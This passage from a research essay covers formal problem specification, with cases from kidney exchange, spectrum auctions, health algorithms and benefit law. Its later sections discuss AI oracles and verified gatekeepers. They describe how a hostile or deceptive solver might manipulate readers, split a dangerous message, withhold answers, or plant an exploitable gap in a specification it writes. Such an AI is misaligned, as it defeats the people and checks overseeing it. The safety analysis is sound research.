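| 1 | A | B |
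| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or with pair 3. Let x₁₂ and x₁₃ be 1 if the corresponding swap takes place and 0 otherwise. Pair 1 has only one kidney to offer, so the solver maximizes the number of transplants,

2x₁₂ + 2x₁₃, subject to x₁₂ + x₁₃ ≤ 1

The best total is two, and either swap achieves it. Real exchanges also use three-way swaps and chains that start with a donor who has no patient in mind. Once swaps can involve more than two pairs, the problem is NP-hard, so a strong solver is useful.

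The National Kidney Registry in the United States has arranged more than 10,000 transplants since 2008, including 1,744 in 2024. According to *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*, exchanges accounted for a fifth of the kidney transplants that American adults received from living donors in 2021. Some of these patients would eventually have found another kidney, but solving a formal question still produced a large benefit.

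The model gap is measurable here. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* states that 72% of the transplants that Britain's sharing scheme identifies go ahead. The others fail because of information that was not available when the matching program ran, such as a later blood test or a donor's illness. Doctors learn of such problems before they operate, so a failure usually means a lost match rather than a harmed patient.

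Nothing in the mathematics favors the patient in pair 2 or the patient in pair 3, so unless someone states a rule, the choice depends on details of the solver. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people recruited online to choose between imaginary patients. Respondents chose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that profile, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank in 56%. The researchers turned the answers into weights for each profile and used them only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. In simulations, the order in which the weights ranked the profiles greatly changed the chances of patients with hard-to-match blood types, but the exact weights mattered little beyond that. The researchers did not propose adopting the results, since doctors, patients and policymakers would need a say.

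Even which kidneys count as "compatible" is partly a decision, because doctors can now transplant across some blood-type barriers with extra treatment. *Novel Allocation Strategies Can Boost Kidney Exchange Programs* simulated a program that allowed this for certain hard-to-match patients and gave some of them priority. The share who got a transplant rose from 44% to 53% among incompatible pairs and from 20% to 34% among blood type O patients, through matches that a better solver could not have made under the old rules.

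### Repacking television stations

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to companies for mobile internet. It offered each station a price for giving up its channel and lowered the offers round by round. Any station that refused could stay on air, perhaps on a different channel, so before lowering an offer the Commission had to know whether there would still be a channel for that station.

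This is a search question in which each remaining station needs one channel from a permitted list, and no two stations can have a forbidden combination of channels, such as channel 20 for two nearby stations. A "yes" answer comes with a list of channel assignments that a computer can check almost instantly.

*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2018) describes the solver, SATFC. It ran eight algorithms in parallel and, in the paper's tests, solved more than 95% of the problems within the short time available. When SATFC ran out of time, the auction treated the station as one that would not fit and stopped lowering its price. Failures could therefore make the government pay too much but could not create interference. The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters. After costs, more than $7 billion was left for the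 national debt.

Officials had settled the contested questions before the solver ran. Congress protected full-power stations and one class of low-power stations, which left thousands of other low-power stations without a guaranteed channel. The Commission ruled that a station could lose up to 0.5% of its audience to interference from any one other station. That limit was a fixed input to the solver, although a viewer who lost reception might have chosen a different one.

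### Cost in place of need

Sometimes officials choose a measurable target without noticing that they have taken a side. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that used predicted medical costs to select patients for extra care. It predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. But among patients at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Less money had been spent on Black patients who were equally ill, partly because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm rated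 them as less needy. The researchers calculated that selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost. This reduced the disparity, measured in excess chronic conditions, by 84%. The target had to change because a more accurate prediction of cost would have preserved the bias. The new target isn't neutral either. It counts only the conditions doctors have diagnosed, and a hospital that wants to save money might prefer patients whose costs it can reduce over the sickest patients.

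### Benefit rules as programs

Tax and benefit laws already look like specifications. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for them, in which lawyers and programmers write code beside each article of the law. A legal text usually states a general rule and then, perhaps pages later, its exceptions. The language keeps that structure, and if two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one.

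When the researchers translated France's family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Translation also exposes gaps in the law. For example, if a claimant has one month from 31 January to apply, the deadline could be 28 February or 1 March, and standard software libraries give different answers. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes a tool that looks for such ambiguities and found several in the French housing benefit rules. A programmer who overlooks an ambiguity decides a legal question by accident. Once the tool reports it, an official with the authority to interpret the rule can decide instead.

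Officials also still have to establish the facts. American tax law lets people exclude up to $250,000 of the profit on a home if they owned it and used it as their principal residence for two of the previous five years. A program can count the days, but if the seller lived in two houses, someone has to judge which was the principal residence.

AI is making the translation cheaper. In *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had language models turn tax rules and cases into logic programs, and a symbolic solver calculated the tax. Translating the rules in advance and supplying relevant worked examples brought the estimated cost, including penalties for mistakes, well below the $270 that the average American spends on filing, though the test used simplified statutes and invented cases. Researchers at Georgetown University tried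 AI on real food-assistance and Medicaid rules in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) and concluded that the models could help but needed outside sources and repeated human review. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still cannot determine what the legislature meant by "one month" if it never considered the point.

Governments have also begun to use AI to learn what people want. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it identified nearly the same themes as officials had. *Optimization Meets Participation* proposes using language models to help residents shape school zones, because people usually have to state their preferences before they have seen any feasible map, which was also a problem in Boston. Both tools could help officials describe a disagreement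 accurately, but not decide how much weight each side deserves.

### Why no formula can simply add up what people want

One might hope to avoid that decision with a neutral rule for combining preferences. Suppose three families rank timetables X, Y and Z:

| Family | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Majority voting therefore produces no best timetable, and if officials hold the votes one after another, the order of the votes decides the winner.

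The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. The group's choice between X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always prevail.

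A community has to give something up. The theorem doesn't apply to the Boston formula, which adds penalties instead of combining rankings, but someone then has to decide how many minutes of a teenager's sleep are worth one family's childcare problem. Often one option beats all the others, and the theorem doesn't imply that every compromise is arbitrary. It does mean that "do what people want" is an incomplete specification when people want different things.

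### What formal rules bring into the open

Defenders of formal rules reply that officials make these choices anyway, and that discretion hides them. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that an algorithm can make trade-offs easier to examine than a human decision, if the law requires suitable records. Investigators can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed, which they can't do with an official's judgment.

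The best evidence for this comes from cases where people found an objectionable choice and removed it. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the problem with health scores because the algorithm had an explicit target. In the United States, a published formula rates the quality of kidneys from deceased donors. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* lists the donor's race or ethnicity among the formula's inputs, along with age and medical history. Critics could see that the formula used race, whereas a surgeon with the same bias might never have written it down. They objected, and the transplant network removed race from the formula in 2024.

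Boston's old school start times are another example. The city had not restructured them since 1990, and the inequality between schools lasted for decades although nobody had voted for it. Once the new plan stated its goals and the start times meant to meet them, people could argue about both.

But writing a choice as a number does not make it public. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in many kidney exchanges as opaque and set ad hoc by committees. Parents in Boston saw their new bell times but not the trade-offs behind them. The *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers vary costs, preferences and student health, but only after the plan had failed. Ito thinks the simulation would have been extremely useful from the start. It might also have provoked an earlier revolt, since disclosure helps people see what they would lose as well as what others would gain. I think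 the case for transparency is a convincing reason to publish formal rules, but publishing them does not ensure that the public will accept them.

### Policy questions that can be closed

A solver that knows nothing about Boston could calculate how many more buses the city would need if no school's bell time moved by more than an hour, the limit Michelle Wu, then a city councillor, demanded in 2017. It could list which of a million recorded households would lose money under a draft benefit rule, or find a case in which two clauses conflict. These answers don't end a dispute, but they stop people from arguing about consequences a computer can work out. As Martin told MuckRock, an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" but can narrow the options to good ones.

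Further conditions must hold for a solver's answer to become the decision itself, as it nearly does in kidney exchange and did in the spectrum auction. In both cases, an authority that most participants accepted had already set the goal, and the formal statement of the problem needed only measurable facts, such as blood types and predicted interference. These conditions are close to the ones Krentsel and colleagues list, so the two successes fit the view that how much value survives depends on the problem.

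Both systems also let people refuse. A station could turn down the Commission's offer, and a kidney donor can withdraw on the morning of the operation. Each refusal reveals a preference that the specification left out, when the person knows exactly what is offered. Families in Boston could not decline a 7:15 school start, so they had to defeat the whole plan. San Francisco's officials could reject a schedule within a minute of seeing it, before it took effect.

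## Whether keeping the world out of the question makes the solver safer

San Francisco's officials could judge a timetable by looking at it, and they had no reason to suspect the program that produced it. But a very capable AI may give answers that are too long to read, and people may not know what goals its training has given it.

Closed formal questions offer two kinds of protection. If developers keep facts about people out of both the solver's training and its questions, a solver with harmful goals has little information it could use to pursue them. If a fixed procedure checks the answer, people can use the answer without trusting the solver. Developers can have either protection without the other. For example, a model trained on the internet can still submit its proofs to a checker.

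### What an ignorant solver could not do

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for keeping AI systems ignorant of people. They imagine that an AI system designs a city's transit network and that human inspectors like the design. If the system knows about transit but not about people, the inspectors' approval is good evidence that the design works. If it has also learned what people approve of, the design may just be good at winning approval. They compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, so that a high score is weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

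A solver's ignorance of the world would also limit the damage from programming mistakes. An AI that pursues the exact opposite of its intended goal is less dangerous if that goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy people. A system that predicts human reactions accurately needs only a small change to start manipulating people.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that such a system is hard to put to good use. Someone has to turn each useful task into one that doesn't depend on knowing about people, without help from an AI that understands people. Some information about people will leak in anyway, because a transit network is for human passengers and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

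Engineering questions reveal more about the world. David Dalrymple, who designed a British research programme on safe AI, has proposed a strict standard under which training data should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms obeyed Bohr's early model. Number theory meets this standard, but a question about faster processors would not, because the solver needs to know how real atoms behave and what today's factories can make. The lift question contained distances from a real motor and sensor, and the search for a schizophrenia drug contained the coordinates of a human receptor. Such facts are far less useful for deceiving people than a library of novels, but it is unclear how much a strong solver could infer from them.

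A bigger problem is that the strongest solvers, including those behind the mathematical results of 2026, learned from human text and so already know about the world. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, came closer to the ideal of a solver ignorant of the world, because it learned largely by proving statements in Lean. But a language model had translated many of those statements from human mathematics.

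Indirect evidence also suggests that specialized systems have trouble keeping up with general models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to pay a team to develop AI for its safety tools, but cancelled the competition in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. This was a forecast, and the planned systems might also have been trained on plenty of text about people. A proper test would train two models with the same computing power, one of them only on formal mathematics and code, and compare them on hardware and software proofs that neither had seen. Until a formal-only model does well on such a test, closed questions will usually go to solvers trained on a great deal of text about people.

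### Rewards that make manipulation pointless

A knowledgeable solver might still be safe if it had nothing to gain from manipulating anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two oracle designs based on this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assume that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the question is what profit a company will make.

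1. The oracle writes down a prediction, o.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the prediction from everyone, which it does with a small probability p.
3. If the prediction is hidden, an automatic system waits for the real profit, F, and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)².
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero and people switch it off before they read the prediction.

Let μ be the average profit when nobody sees the prediction, and σ² its variance. The expected reward is then

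−p · [σ² + (μ − o)²]

which is highest when o = μ. A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads it.

The drawback is that the prediction describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was made public, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network should predict 6, but the company makes 7.8 once that prediction is public. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do better to predict 10.5, because the company would then make 10.5.

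The answer to a closed formal question, such as the shortest route through a table of distances, stays the same whoever reads it, and the checker can reward the oracle immediately. By contrast, an oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is hidden.

The other design, a low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for half the answer each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the oracles could then each supply half of a dangerous message, unless people can check the first half before they request the second. Half a chip layout usually can't be checked on its own. This design therefore suits short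 answers and excludes most of the long programs, proofs and layouts that make formal questions valuable.

Both designs also assume that the oracle pursues only its reward for the current question. If training produced some other goal, the counterfactual oracle might send a manipulative message anyway. The low-bandwidth oracle could still only choose answers from its list.

### Accepting a random good-enough answer

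Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes a method that works even if the solver has hostile goals. It requires people to accept an answer that is merely good enough. Fischer assumes that only a small fraction of the answers that pass the test are dangerous, because a passing answer that also serves a hidden purpose should be rare.

People then choose a random hash function, which assigns every possible answer a number from 1 to m, and accept only answers numbered 1. For suitable hash functions,

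P(a dangerous answer remains) ≤ |D| / m

P(no good-enough answer remains) ≤ m / |S|

Suppose that 10³⁰ chip layouts pass the test and 10¹² of them contain a hidden flaw. With m = 10²⁰, the chance that any flawed layout remains is at most one in 100 million, and about ten billion good-enough layouts should remain. A computer can easily check that the solver's layout passes the test and has the right number.

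In practice, nobody knows the sizes of S and D. If the solver returns nothing, people may be tempted to lower m, and Fischer warns that a deceptive solver could withhold answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to pass. The extra condition also makes the search harder, which would matter little in Impagliazzo's Algorithmica, where P = NP, but might make the problem too hard for a real solver.

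The method also needs a program that can recognize a good-enough answer, and most answers that pass must be harmless. A commenter on Fischer's post thought this second condition would often fail. In their example, an oracle plans a search for a cancer cure on rented computers. The plan contains nothing malicious, but it leaves a database with its default password, which lets strangers copy the oracle and remove its safeguards. Fischer replied that protection from a superintelligent adversary would still be extremely useful, and that people can guard against ordinary accidents in other ways, such as keeping the oracle's computer offline.

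The commenter added that a solver with a single bit of influence could choose the less secure of two databases. Another reader pointed out that this misdescribes the choice. If two answers remain, the solver can pick between two random complete plans, but it can't decide which detail they differ on.

Fischer's method seems sound given its assumptions, but a randomly chosen acceptable answer is only as safe as a typical acceptable answer. That may be safe enough for a chip layout with a thorough test. The method would not have helped with lean-zip's file parser, because nobody had written a requirement for the parser.

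### Writing the world into the question

One response to missing requirements is to put much more of the world into the specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for AI systems with three additional parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The world model is an environment model in the sense used here, and the safety specification contains the requirements.

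The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. People should then expect the plan to be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready. They also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, such as an upper limit on risk, so it has no reason to keep optimizing.

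This proposal gives up much of the protection that comes from the solver's ignorance. To find an acceptable answer, the solver may need a model of how patients respond to a drug, which is knowledge about people. Dalrymple and colleagues still keep one role for a fairly ignorant AI, which would prove theorems, interact only with a proof checker and learn only from mathematics and computer science. Other AI systems with broader knowledge could help write the world model.

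*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that such models are far out of reach for the most serious threats. NASA engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would be much harder. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to start a simulation are also missing, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took years to make and fills 1.4 petabytes. A proof about a DNA synthesis machine also does little for a buyer who cannot tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof.

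Nora Ammann, who helped write the original paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a system safe, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Martínez Suñé added that the approach does not require proving a failure rate of zero. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro wrote that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify.

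Another commenter called Dickson's virus example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That goal is much easier. A synthesizer could compare each order with a list of known dangers, though a new virus that wasn't on the list would get through. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would limit the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and that proposal faces most of Dickson's difficulties.

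Ammann is right that rough models can support sound guarantees, but caution limits what a system can do. A model that allows for every possible reaction to a sentence would be sound, but it would stop a chatbot from saying almost anything. A critic of Ammann's reply asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover if it applied only to tasks that people can verify formally.

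Even for software, some harms are hard to specify. One commenter on Dickson's essay asked how to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Engineers can prove that their own program resists attack, but they cannot list every way it might harm other systems. Omohundro clarified that his main aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which is more achievable than proving that an AI is harmless but leaves the AI free to cause harm elsewhere.

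### What ARIA changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, is the largest practical test of these ideas described so far in this report. It set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams received funding in April 2025 for applications.

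ARIA then moved £18 million from training specialized AI to building general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a second round of applications involving physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), written after she took over as director, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had also undermined the assumption that developers might not release dangerous models openly. A gatekeeper controls only the AI behind it, so it offers little protection from someone who can use a similar model without one.

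ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes work in eight-week sprints, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says the teams should produce security-critical software ready for real use. An earlier team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, but it is still developing the products. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because the need is urgent. The choice also fits the view that value survives best behind a formal interface, which software has and supply chains mostly lack.

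### When the AI also writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main thing people have to trust. Ammann expects this in a thesis that calls for tools to reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the machine should check the answer while people check the question. Few people could check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem's statement is short. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is "worse than no proof at all", but expects checking a translation to be much easier than checking a proof.

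That is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof about Signal depends on roughly 26,000 lines that people must trust. If an AI writes those lines too, a reviewer has to look for deliberate omissions as well as honest mistakes. The AI could leave a gap in the specification and exploit it in the program, and the checker would accept the result. Fischer's method would not prevent this, because no program can test whether a specification matches what people meant.

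Writing a good specification also requires knowledge of what people want. An AI with that knowledge may be able to predict which omissions a reviewer will miss, so the problem with the transit design could recur in writing the specification, where people have no formal check to rely on. Developers could use one AI system to write specifications and another to answer them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticize proposed specifications and find cases where two versions differ. This should catch many mistakes, but it would be less reliable if the critic shared the writer's hidden goals or blind spots.

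People therefore have to choose how much isolation to give up. It would be safer to write every specification themselves and send it to a solver trained only on formal material, but this would work only for problems they already know how to specify, such as theorems and comparisons between circuits. If a knowledgeable AI wrote the specifications, people could ask about far more of what they care about, but their safety would depend on how well they reviewed its work.

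Researchers could test whether people can catch flaws in AI-written specifications by having an AI write specifications for real software components and secretly telling it to leave an exploitable gap in half of them. Reviewers with good tools and a realistic amount of time would then look for the gaps. If they still found nearly all of them as the AI became more capable, people could safely let AI write specifications and would gain little from using a solver that knows nothing about the world. If they missed more as the AI improved, people would have good reason to keep writing the specifications themselves and accept a narrower range of answers.
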